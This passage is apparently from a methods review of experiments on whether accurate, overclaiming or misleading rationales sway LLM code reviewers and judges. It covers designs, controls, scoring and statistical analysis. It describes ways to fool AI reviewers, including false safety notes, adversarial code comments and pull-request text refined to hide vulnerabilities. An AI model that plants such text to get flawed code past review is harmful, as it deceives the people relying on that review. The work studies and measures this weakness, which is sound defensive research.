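| Tapwal and colleagues | Source labels | Yes | Label only | No | Label only |
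| Brown and colleagues | An expert's verdict | No, the agent's own account stays | Where the judge had been wrong | No | Bare verdict |

ribrewguy is the only one of these to vary an author's account of work with planted bugs, but has no accurate arm. Liu and Gao have true and false statements about the same code, but their notes come from a tool. Outside programming, Cai and colleagues come close, since their judges saw right and wrong answers with no explanation, with several kinds of explanation and with placebos. They have no arm for overclaiming.

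The related work that Liu and Gao survey doesn't fill the gap either. The closest study in their account is *ALIBI*, in which Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) put made-up tool reports into code comments. It tests only claims that code is safe and has no true claim about the same operation for comparison.

The experiments also differ in how they measure detection. The next table omits the study by Tapwal and colleagues because its summaries contain no defects to detect.

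| Experiment | Clean controls | Placebo | Reviews of each item per arm | What counts as a detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spadini and colleagues | None | None | One per person | The reviewer reports the planted bug |
| ribrewguy | One change | None | 2 | Keywords for the planted bug |
| Shahriar and colleagues | 435 repaired functions (C and C++ only) | None | 1, and 3 on a subset | A verdict of "vulnerable" |
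| Liu and Gao | 187 repaired functions | True notes about other operations | 1 | A verdict of "vulnerable" |
| Brown and colleagues | Successful runs | Text of equal length, in one test | 3, majority verdict | A verdict that matches the record |

The experiments that check whether the reviewer named the planted bug use two programs and six changes in total. Those with hundreds of items record only the reviewer's verdict. Reviewers also had different access to the work. Brown and colleagues gave their judges tools for inspecting the finished work, while Shahriar and colleagues and Liu and Gao showed their models a single function.

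### Confounds in the rationale

A rationale adds length, which can make a model reason less well whatever the text contains. This probably matters little in the larger experiments. Brown and colleagues added one sentence to a long record. Liu and Gao added at most twelve notes to a function, and their notes about irrelevant operations left accuracy unchanged. Length is a more serious problem when the rationale is an entire working conversation, and a placebo of the same length is the way to measure its effect.

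An accurate rationale gives the reviewer information that can change its leaning, so it is not a neutral baseline. When Liu and Gao gave deepseek-flash true notes about the operations near the repair, the model correctly cleared 13 percentage points more of the patched functions (p = 0.036). It also found 4 points fewer of the vulnerable ones, but that difference could be due to chance. An experiment that compares a misleading rationale only with an accurate one therefore can't separate the effects of the two.

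Matching the accurate and misleading texts for detail is difficult. In the invented `read_sample` function, which fails to reject negative indexes, the misleading rationale says that the function checks the index against both ends of the array. An equally detailed accurate sentence would say that it checks only the upper end, which nearly reveals the defect. One solution is to also attach the misleading sentence to the clean twin, where it is true, so that the true and false claims are identical in length, detail and tone.

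Liu and Gao's results allow a rough version of this comparison. With true notes, deepseek-chat flagged about 33% of the patched functions. It flagged 64% of the vulnerable functions when they had false assurances and 75% when they had true notes, which gives a d′ of about 0.8 with false assurances and about 1.1 with true notes. The false assurances therefore seem to have reduced discrimination as well as detection. These estimates are crude because the 83 vulnerable and 67 patched functions don't all form pairs, and because the true notes on the vulnerable functions included warnings about the defect.

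False statements are also harder to write than true ones, because the experimenter has to invent a falsehood that fits the code rather than describe what the code does. Liu and Gao built false alarms in several ways, and deepseek-chat refuted some kinds more often than others. When asked to verify each claim, it refuted 93% of the concerns copied from the vulnerable version and every false claim that a check was missing from an operation near the repair. It refuted only 70% of such claims about other operations. If a misleading arm fails to mislead, the reviewers may have been careful or the falsehoods may have been unconvincing. Reporting results separately for each way of constructing the falsehoods helps to tell which.

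A blatant claim can make a reviewer suspicious, so a null result may also come from two opposite effects cancelling out. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, a SAFE label raised Mistral's detection rate by 3.4 points over the neutral prompt, while a statement that the code had passed its pre-merge checks lowered it by 9.4 points. Testing only the label would have led to the conclusion that reassurance doesn't mislead Mistral. Liu and Gao report that Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities by repeatedly refining the pull-request text, but that blunt templates could backfire.

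Bluntness doesn't always backfire, though. In Brown and colleagues' study, the judge gave more weight to notes with more certain wording. Since nobody can predict how a given reviewer will react, an experiment needs more than one wording for each arm.

### Confounds in the work

Several experiments take their defects from public collections that the reviewing model may have seen in training. Liu and Gao acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but argue that it would affect every arm alike and so couldn't explain differences between arms. That is a good defence of the claim that an effect exists, but memorisation could still bias the estimate of its size. A model that has memorised a function's fault may resist a false assurance that would mislead it on unfamiliar code.

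Memory can also mislead a reviewer. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts examine how four models explained their verdicts on 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as the catalogue number of a known vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The other three models cited outside knowledge in at most 2% of theirs. On one function from the Linux kernel, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both versions and cited a catalogued vulnerability of a different type.

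Bugs written for the experiment avoid this problem for a while. ribrewguy's six changes were new to the models that reviewed them, but later models may train on them because they are now published. Experimenters can also use faults that developers repaired after the model's training data ended, but they have to replace these faults with each new model.

A real defect left in a clean control affects both arms equally only if the rationale doesn't change how often the reviewer notices it. An alarming cue might make a reviewer look harder and find that defect in both the clean and the defective version, and verdict scoring would count the find in the clean version as a false alarm. Detection and false alarms would then rise together, as they did for Shahriar and colleagues' models, even though the reviewer had become better at finding defects. Verdict counts can't show how many of those models'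 extra false alarms were responses to real defects.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Detections have the same problem, because a reviewer can call defective code defective without having found the defect. Every vulnerable function in Hu and colleagues' audit had a use-after-free fault, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The next table shows how often each model flagged a vulnerable function and how often it identified the fault as a use-after-free. The first column of figures is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

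| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Right type of fault named | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 69% | 16% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 56% | 13% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 26B | about 66% | 3% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 64% | 13% | 46% |

Counting verdicts would give GPT-5.5 more than four times as many detections as counting correct diagnoses. The true figure is probably between the two, because a reviewer can describe the right fault but misname it. Even so, a rationale that lowers "vulnerable" verdicts by ten points may have suppressed very few real detections or most of them.

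Verdict scoring can also miss anchoring. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that deletes entries from a cache. An outdated comment beside one function call says that the call removes the entry, but it removes only the entry's key from an index. The fault is a few lines later, where the program releases the entry and then reads its name for a log message. The model they tested gave the right verdict and the right fault type, use-after-free. But it blamed the wrong line because it relied on the comment and treated the earlier call as releasing the entry. A second model, which they used to judge the explanation, also relied on the comment.

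A developer who followed that report would change a correct line. An experiment that compared verdicts with and without the comment would find no difference, although the comment had changed what the reviewer detected. Scoring by location helps only if the allowed margin is small. The reported line is four lines from the faulty one, so a scorer that allowed a margin of five lines would count the report as correct. The scorer needs to check both the location and the reviewer's description of what goes wrong there.

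Other researchers already score this way. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gives ten inexpensive models four attempts each at finding 95 catalogued vulnerabilities, and a blinded judge decides whether a report strictly rediscovers the known one. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), which scores security-analysis tools against programs with known weaknesses, points out that an analyst still has to judge which weakness each reported threat matches, because their descriptions may differ. An experimenter can have two people match a sample independently and report how often they agree.

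Scoring by location requires the reviewer to give a location and a reason, and that request can change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested five models with three prompts on more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The first prompt asked only whether the code met its requirement, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for both an explanation and a corrected version. The models made more errors as the prompt asked for more, mainly by reporting faults in correct code.

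In the longer prompts, the verdict came before the explanation, as in Shahriar and colleagues' format. So for a model without a separate reasoning stage, the change probably came from the request to justify the verdict, not from writing the justification. Models may take a request for a correction as a sign that something needs correcting.

If every arm uses the same response format, the format can't create a difference between arms, but it can still affect the size of a difference by changing how much more a reviewer can flag. Results are also hard to compare across experiments because ribrewguy asked for open-ended findings, Shahriar and colleagues for ten words after the verdict, and Liu and Gao for step-by-step reasoning before it.

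### Disagreement about which direction reviewers follow

The three experiments with hundreds of defective and sound items differ on whether reassurance or criticism sways reviewers more. Liu and Gao found that models trusted claims of safety but checked warnings. Brown and colleagues found that judges were easier to persuade to condemn good work than to approve bad work. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues in either direction mostly changed how willing the models were to flag anything.

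Brown and colleagues' result depends heavily on the material. The table gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that the expert's note overturned, with and without SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs that supplied about half the records.

| Judge | All data: notes asserting failure / success | Without SWE-bench Verified: failure / success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 43% / 25% | 55% / 24% |
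| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% / 13% | 33% / 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% / 12% | 29% / 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23% / 28% | 55% / 24% |

Without the software repairs, all four judges deferred more often to notes asserting failure than to notes asserting success. With the repairs included, two of the four deferred slightly more often to notes asserting success. The same judge can therefore lean in opposite directions on different kinds of work, so a general tendency in the models can't fully explain the results.

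One possible explanation is that some claims are easier for reviewers to check than others. Liu and Gao named one operation in each alarm, while Brown and colleagues did not specify in their note which requirements were unmet. Shahriar and colleagues' earlier verdicts also lacked detail, and they fit this explanation. When the researchers weakened the verdict from an explicit label to a vague remark about pre-merge checks, the effect of the reassuring version fell by more than half in five of the models, but the effect of the alarming version stayed at about 8 points.

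Specific claims don't always lead reviewers to check them, though. In the test where Brown and colleagues varied the wording, the notes listed particular kinds of error, and Sonnet still accepted most of them when the note stated them as fact. Those notes didn't point to any place in the record, so a reviewer may need to know where to look as well as what to look for.

The source of the claim is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Each of the three experiments used the same source for its reassuring and alarming claims, so trust in that source alone would strengthen both. The source could produce the conflict only if reviewers believed an expert's criticism more readily than the same expert's praise, or a tool's assurances more readily than its alarms. Brown and colleagues compared experts, automated checkers and other sources, but only in notes that asserted errors.

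The task probably matters more. Brown and colleagues' judges had to decide whether an agent had met all of a task's requirements, so a single unmet requirement justified failing it. A judge inclined to agree with a note asserting failure can often find an unmet requirement. In a web research task about the films of several actors, a footnote in the agent's answer identified a cast page but didn't give its address. Without the note, the judge reasoned that the footnote implied the address and passed the answer. With the note, it decided that the same footnote was missing a link and failed the answer. A judge inclined to agree with a note asserting success would have to explain away a real fault.

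The exception also fits, because the records in SWE-bench Verified often include passing tests that the agent ran. Brown and colleagues suggest that these tests make success easier to believe, although they suspect that the judges had seen the benchmark in training. Liu and Gao's experiment left less room for interpretation because the question was narrower and the alarm concerned a check that was visibly present.

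Shahriar and colleagues' result may not conflict with the others. Most of their models could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones, so they had little chance of detecting a false claim, whether it called vulnerable code safe or repaired code vulnerable.

*Can Adversarial Code Comments Fool AI Security Reviewers?* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples, according to Liu and Gao. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that the study tested eight models and that the comments induced 28 individual misses. That count is hard to interpret without the number of defects that models found only when the comments were present. The sample is also too small to exclude a modest effect. If the comments made one model miss ten defects and find four others that it had missed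 without them, McNemar's test would give a p of 0.18.

An experiment could test the first explanation by crossing the direction of a claim with its specificity. For the gpac function, which lacked a check for negative values of `pps_id`, four notes would be enough:

| | Reassuring | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "Line 11 rejects negative values of pps_id." | "Nothing rejects negative values of pps_id." |
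| Bare verdict | "This function is safe." | "This function is vulnerable." |

All notes would come from the same source, and each would accompany both the vulnerable and the patched version. If checkability explains the conflict, the specific notes should reproduce Liu and Gao's asymmetry and the bare verdicts should weaken or reverse it. Repeating the experiment with an author, a tool and an expert as the source would test whether the effect of direction depends on the source. Testing the effect of the task would require equivalent notes on work with many loosely worded requirements.

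### A design that combines the controls

A five-arm design for code review, with the original four arms and a placebo, deals with most of these confounds. Every text has two sentences of about the same length, and each arm differs as little as possible from the one it is compared with. In the `read_sample` example, the purpose sentence says that the function copies one stored reading so that the display code no longer touches the array. A neutral sentence might say that this is the second of three changes planned for the week.

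| Arm | Text | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no text) | A second set of reviews without text | Changes due to chance |
| Placebo | Two neutral sentences | None | The presence of any text |
| Accurate | Purpose, then a neutral sentence | Placebo | Knowing what the change is for |
| Overclaiming | Purpose, then "I have tested this thoroughly and am confident in it." | Accurate | The author's confidence |
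| Misleading | Purpose, then "The function checks the index against both ends of the array." | Accurate | The specific claim |

The same text accompanies both the defective version and the clean version, so the reviewer can't tell from the text alone which version it has. Before the main run, the experimenter writes two wordings of each text, gives each wording to half of the pairs, and uses a separate model that sees only the text to test whether the text leaks clues.

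Reviewers in every arm, including the one without a rationale, get the same request to list each defect with its line and what would go wrong, and then give a verdict. This format may itself make reviewers flag more. Asking for only a verdict in a small additional set of reviews would show how much the format matters.

Each combination of arm and version gets three reviews in fresh contexts, or 30 reviews per pair. The second set without text adds six, so 100 pairs would take 3,600 reviews from each model. The second set provides the comparison with chance that Brown and colleagues lacked. Testing the reviewer's access to tools as a separate factor would double the number of reviews.

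The scorer compares one finding at a time with a description of the known defect, without knowing which arm the finding came from. The experimenter first has to remove phrases such as "contrary to the author's description", which would reveal that a rationale was present. A finding counts as a detection if it correctly locates the defect and explains the failure. On the clean version, a report of the same defect is a false alarm. Two people sort the remaining findings on both versions into real defects and mistakes, so that a reviewer who finds another real defect gets credit for it.

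The same design needs many more participants with human reviewers, because a person can review only one of the ten combinations of arm and version for a given pair. Matching the three reviews per combination would take thirty people. Rotating the arms lets the same thirty people review other pairs, as long as the experimenter doesn't reveal any of the defects until the end.

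## Estimating the size of the effect

All of these designs produce a list of verdicts. The experimenter then has to estimate how much the rationale changed the verdicts and how much of that change could be due to chance. A poor choice of measure can make a harmless rationale look harmful.

### Choosing what to report

The difference in detection rate is the rate with the rationale minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The odds ratio is the odds of detection with the rationale divided by the odds without it. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5, and the odds ratio is 1.5 / 4, or about 0.38. The change in false alarms is the false alarm rate on clean controls with the rationale minus the rate without it. The contrast of contrasts is the difference in detection rate minus the change in false alarms, and it is zero when both rates fall by the same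 number of points.

In the next table, all the figures are invented, and each change is from no rationale to a rationale.

| Reviewer | Detection | False alarms | Difference in detection | Odds ratio | Change in false alarms | Contrast of contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% → 60% | 30% → 30% | −20 | 0.38 | 0 | −20 |
| B | 80% → 60% | 30% → 10% | −20 | 0.38 | −20 | 0 |
| C | 98% → 90% | 30% → 30% | −8 | 0.18 | 0 | −8 |

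Reviewers A and B are the two outcomes from the first section's example of an overclaiming rationale, and they differ only in the last two columns. Reviewer C loses fewer detections than A but has the more extreme odds ratio, because its misses rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, while A's only double. Estimating how many more defects will get through requires the difference in percentage points. The odds ratio is more useful for comparing easy defects with hard ones, since a reviewer who already finds 98% has little room to improve.

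The contrast of contrasts also depends on the scale. When the label in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment changed from SAFE to VULNERABLE, Claude flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the benign ones. In percentage points, the contrast is about −4, which suggests a small loss of discrimination. In odds ratios, the effects are almost equal, at 5.2 for vulnerable functions and 4.9 for benign ones, and d′ hardly changed. The contrast in points was negative because the detection rate started closer to 100% than the false-alarm rate did, so it had less room to rise. Experimenters should therefore publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the contrast on either scale.

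### A paired test on 83 functions

In Liu and Gao's first set, deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Because it reviewed the same functions both times, the verdicts form pairs, and the published figures imply these counts:

| | Found with false assurances | Missed with false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Found with true notes | 52 | 10 |
| Missed with true notes | 1 | 20 |

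The model found 62 of the 83 functions with true notes and 53 with false assurances. In 11 discordant pairs, it found the function in one arm and missed it in the other: 10 were found only with true notes and 1 only with false assurances. The other 72 functions had the same outcome in both arms and don't affect the difference, which is (10 − 1) / 83, or about 11 percentage points.

McNemar's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the discordant pairs at least this unevenly. If the false assurances had no effect, each of the 11 functions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 11 tosses of a fair coin. Of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 sequences of tosses, one has no heads and 11 have exactly one, so 12 are at least as lopsided as the observed result in that direction. Another 12 are at least as lopsided in the other direction, so p is 24 / 2,048, or 0.012.

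Ignoring the pairing would hide the effect, because differences in difficulty between the functions would no longer cancel out. A test that treats 62 out of 83 and 53 out of 83 as results from separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.13.

The experimenter can get an interval with the bootstrap, a resampling method. A program draws 83 functions at random from the original 83, putting each one back before the next draw, so some functions appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both verdicts for each function it draws, calculates the difference for the new set, and repeats the process many times. Liu and Gao used 2,000 repetitions, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 4 to 18 points. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a paired difference gives almost the same interval.

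The odds ratio here is 0.60 when calculated from the overall rates, as (53/30) / (62/21), but 1/10 when calculated from the discordant pairs. The first describes the effect on the average function, and the second describes the effect on the odds of detection for a given function. Most of these functions were so easy or so hard that the false assurances didn't change the verdict, and the second ratio leaves them out. The second ratio is also very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.70. A report that gives an odds ratio should state which calculation it used.

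### Flips that happen without a rationale

A flip rate is another measure computed from the same verdicts. For example, the harmful flip rate of Brown and colleagues covers only items that the judge got right without a note. Some of those correct verdicts were luck, so the judge will do worse on these items on average when it judges them again, even if the note has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

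Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of detecting each of 100 defects, and a rationale doesn't change that chance at all. The reviewer sees every defect once without the rationale and once with it. On average, the results are:

| | Found with the rationale | Missed with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Found without it | 64 | 16 |
| Missed without it | 16 | 4 |

The reviewer finds 80 defects both times but misses 16 of the original 80 the second time, a flip rate of 20%. If the second verdict is the majority of three runs, the chance of a miss falls to 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104, so about 10% of the original detections still flip. Total detections would then rise from 80 to about 90 because a majority of three is more reliable than one run, so both arms need the same number of runs.

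The table also shows how to check a published flip rate. When the added text has no effect, flips from right to wrong should be about as common as flips from wrong to right. Brown and colleagues' counts, which cover about 980 items per judge, allow this check:

| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 287 | 150 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 | 120 |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 | 126 |
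| Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 81 |

Opus and GPT-OSS flipped from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. The difference is too large to be chance, so the notes clearly harmed their verdicts. Sonnet's flips balance overall, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it had 13 from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, a split that chance would produce about once in 4,000 experiments. The notes could have changed a judge's verdicts even where the totals balance. They always contradicted the judge, so a judge that deferred to them would correct some mistakes as well as make new ones.

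Liu and Gao considered analysing flip rates conditioned on the model's first verdict but dropped the idea before their replication. They found that changes to the prompt with no relevant content produced similar flip rates.

Some detections would disappear on a second review even without a rationale. To correct for this, the experimenter runs the arm without a rationale twice, as in the five-arm design. The first set of reviews is used to select the items that the reviewer got right, and the experimenter then counts how many of those the reviewer misses in the second set and in the rationale arm. If 16 of 80 detections disappear in the second set and 28 of 80 in the rationale arm, the rationale accounts for 12 extra misses, or 15 percentage points. The subtraction is fair because both counts come from new reviews of the same selected items. The simple difference in detection rate over all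 items doesn't need this correction, because it counts changes in both directions.

Kaplan (2026) used this kind of check throughout *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of whether fine-tuning made language models more self-interested or more willing to comply with harmful requests. Every version of a model answered every question twice, so the two samples should have differed only by chance. On the self-interest questions, they typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected for a sound procedure.

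The second set of reviews should run at the same time as the other arms. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. An experimenter who ran all the reviews without a rationale on Monday and all the reviews with one on Friday could mistake such a difference for an effect of the rationale.

Regression to the mean can also arise from the choice of defects. An experimenter may use a trial run to find bugs that the reviewer sometimes catches, which seems worthwhile given ribrewguy's perfect Claude scores. If the experimenter keeps the bugs the reviewer caught and reuses those verdicts as the results for the arm without a rationale, detection will appear to fall in every other arm. The selected bugs need new reviews in all arms. Kaplan took this precaution after a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, writing new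 questions for the two that showed the clearest shifts. For self-interest, harmful training lowered the share of answers that declined unneeded resources or influence by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 points on the new questions.

### Several reviews of the same defect

Reviews of the same defect tend to agree, so 300 reviews of 100 defects provide less information than one review each of 300 defects. The UK's AI Security Institute describes evaluation data as nested, with repeated runs inside questions and questions inside subject areas, and warns that researchers often overlook this. Treating every run as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

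For an average difference between two arms, the uncertainty depends on two kinds of variation:

SE² = (τ² + σ² / R) / D

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. D is the number of defects, and R is the number of runs of each defect in each arm. The variance τ² measures how much the rationale's true effect varies between defects, and σ² measures the chance variation in the difference between two single runs. Increasing R shrinks only the second term.

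In this invented example, the reviewer detects each defect about 80% of the time without a rationale and 75% with one, which makes σ² about 0.35. The true effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across defects, so τ² is 0.04.

| Defects | Runs per arm | Reviews in the two arms | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 3 | 600 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 3.6 |
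| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.0 |

With 100 defects, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 2 points. Adding new defects is therefore better than adding runs whenever it takes no more resources. But good seeded defects with clean twins often take a lot of work to make, and three runs of each defect are still much better than one.

The simplest correct analysis resamples defects instead of reviews, keeping all of a defect's runs together across arms, wordings and models. Kaplan had six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole sets of paraphrases 10,000 times. Liu and Gao similarly averaged over seven models that had reviewed the same functions, so they resampled pairs of functions and used the same draw for every model.

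Defects sometimes come in groups. Liu and Gao's main set contains 187 pairs from 60 projects, but 78 come from TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and Vim. Functions from one project may share a style or a kind of mistake, so resampling whole projects would be more cautious.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with grouped questions. The correct standard error of a model's average score was about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one as the grouping became stronger. This understatement is smaller when comparing arms that share the same items, because much of what the items have in common cancels out.

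Resampling can't make up for having very few defects in an experiment. ribrewguy used five planted bugs. Even if a package had lowered the score on all five, a test that counts each bug once would give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, also cites research on how often the bootstrap produces false positives with small samples.

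### A mixed-effects logistic model

A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate the effects on defective and clean items together and also allow for repeated reviews. It takes single verdicts as its data and predicts the probability P that the reviewer flags an item:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + β₃RD + uᵢ + vᵢD + sᵢR + wⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. R is 1 if the reviewer saw the rationale and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for the defective version of a change and 0 for the clean version. The letter i stands for the pair of versions and j for the wording of the rationale.

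| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | How readily the reviewer flags a typical clean item with no rationale |
| β₁ | The rationale's effect on clean items, which is the change in false alarms |
| β₂ | How much more readily the reviewer flags the defective version than the clean one |
| β₃ | The contrast of contrasts, on the scale of log odds |
| uᵢ | How suspicious this pair looks in both versions |
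| vᵢ | How conspicuous this particular defect is |
| sᵢ | How far the rationale's effect on this pair differs from its average effect |
| wⱼ | How far this wording's effect differs from the average wording's (zero when there is no rationale) |

The four β terms are fixed effects, which the experimenter wants to know. The other terms are random effects. The model treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve. A wide curve for sᵢ means that the rationale misleads the reviewer on some defects and not on others.

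For a typical pair, the invented reviewer A from the first table has a β₃ of about −1.0, because its detection fell while its false alarms stayed the same. Reviewer B has a β₁ of −1.35 and a β₃ of +0.37. B's contrast of contrasts was zero in percentage points, but its positive β₃ indicates slightly better discrimination. These coefficients are easier to understand if the experimenter also converts them into percentage points, by predicting each item's probability with and without the rationale and averaging the differences.

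Leaving out a random effect can lose the precision gained from pairing. Mandujano Reyes tested this on six language models that had answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. An analysis with a random effect only for subject gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test. The equivalent mistake here would be to include uᵢ but not vᵢ, which would ignore differences in how easy each defect is to find.

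A mixed model can also fail without an obvious warning. In an early version of Mandujano Reyes's simulation with grouped questions, the software estimated the variation between groups as exactly zero and so fitted the data as if they had no groups. With only two wordings, the data provide almost no information about wⱼ, so it is better to report the result for each wording separately. If the model's interval is much narrower than one from resampling defects, the model is probably missing a random effect.

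Official bodies now recommend mixed models for AI evaluations in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows that these models can estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation comes from each source. The AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits models of the same family with Bayesian methods.

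### How many defects an experiment needs

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For a paired comparison with one verdict per arm, the required number of defects depends on the share of discordant pairs, ψ, and the net difference, δ:

n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. In the example of deepseek-chat and the false assurances, 11 of 83 pairs (13%) were discordant. Suppose we expect the same share in another experiment but a net effect of only 5 points, with the reviewer finding 9% of the defects only without the rationale and 4% only with it. Then n is (0.707 + 0.301)² / 0.0025, or about 400 defects.

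| Discordant pairs | Net effect of 3 points | Net effect of 5 points | Net effect of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,130 | 410 | 100 |
| 25% | 2,180 | 780 | 190 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many defects. An exact test needs slightly more defects than these figures. A contrast of contrasts needs about twice as many pairs if the reviewer's changes on the clean twins vary as much as the changes on the defective versions and the two are unrelated.

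Many experiments are too small to detect modest effects. With 13% discordant pairs, Liu and Gao's 83 functions gave 80% power only for effects of about 11 points or more. The 100 pairs suggested for the five-arm design would detect effects of about 10 points. That might be enough for a specific false claim, but an overclaiming sentence such as "I have tested this thoroughly" could easily have a smaller effect.

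A small experiment also tends to exaggerate any effect it detects. If the true effect is 5 points and only results of about 8 points or more count as significant, every significant result will be too large. Deepseek-chat's 11-point drop may be exaggerated in this way, since the drop was smaller on Liu and Gao's later sets of functions.

Experiments with people need far more reviews because each person sees a defect only once. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% between two separate groups takes about 1,250 independent reviews per group. A paired experiment with 13% discordant pairs needs about 800 reviews in total. Spadini and colleagues had about 20 reviewers for each comparison, which is enough to detect only a very large effect.

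The experimenter has to estimate the share of discordant pairs before the main run. Comparing two small sets of reviews, both without a rationale, gives a starting estimate because it shows how often verdicts change by chance. A reviewer that detects each defect 80% of the time produces 32% discordant pairs between single runs, but only about 19% between majorities of three. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from the statistician Evan Miller in which collecting more responses per question lowered the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, calculates the required number of items and can account for the same items being difficult in both arms.

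### Many arms and many models

The five-arm design has four planned comparisons, which makes 32 tests across eight models. If no rationale had any effect, about 1.6 tests would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Reporting only the significant results would make these chance differences look like real effects.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing each pair of models takes six tests, and at least one was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, the rate fell to about 4%. On the real data from six models, 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant before correction and 3 after.

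Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. The experimenter stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all the later ones as not significant.

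False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of Liu and Gao's seven new models when each was tested alone. Holm's method gives a more cautious result:

| Model | p | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k3 | 0.001 | 0.05 / 7 = 0.0071 | Yes |
| glm-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083 | Yes |
| qwen3.7-flash | 0.012 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | No |
| qwen3.7-max | 0.035 | Process already stopped | No |

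For the remaining three models, the effect was not significant even before correction. The false assurances may still have affected the five models whose results were not significant after correction, but the evidence for an effect on any one of them is weak because seven models were tested.

The answer also depends on which tests count as one family. The result for deepseek-chat (p = 0.012) remains significant under Holm's method if the family contains only the false-assurance tests on the first four models, since the first threshold is 0.0125. If the family also includes the four false-alarm tests, the first threshold is 0.00625, and none of the eight results is significant. The experimenter should define the family before seeing any p-values. Liu and Gao applied Holm's correction when they compared ways of presenting the notes, and they based their main conclusions on pooled and preplanned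 tests rather than on single models.

Choosing a single main comparison avoids much of the difficulty of testing many. For rationales, it could be the difference in detection between the accurate and misleading arms, averaged over all models, with an interval computed by resampling defects. For the secondary comparisons, an experimenter who can tolerate a few false positives may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. *evalci* offers both this method and Holm's, and applies either to every comparison, including any the user might prefer to leave out.

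### Reporting that a rationale made no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that a rationale is harmless. Of Liu and Gao's first 83 functions, qwen-plus detected six only with true notes and five only with false assurances (p = 1.00). But on new functions, false assurances lowered its detection rate by 11 points.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin, for example 5 points in either direction, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the experimenter can report that any effect is smaller than 5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

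For qwen-plus on the first set, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to +5 points, so the data do not rule out a 5-point loss. Reporting the interval would have shown readers that "no significant effect" was compatible with a serious loss.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for every comparison that found no change. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin. The bounds are especially useful when an experiment's tests differ widely in precision. Kaplan's self-interest questions could detect a change of about 3 points in one model, while the 35 harmful requests could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. A null result on the harmful requests is therefore much weaker evidence that nothing changed.

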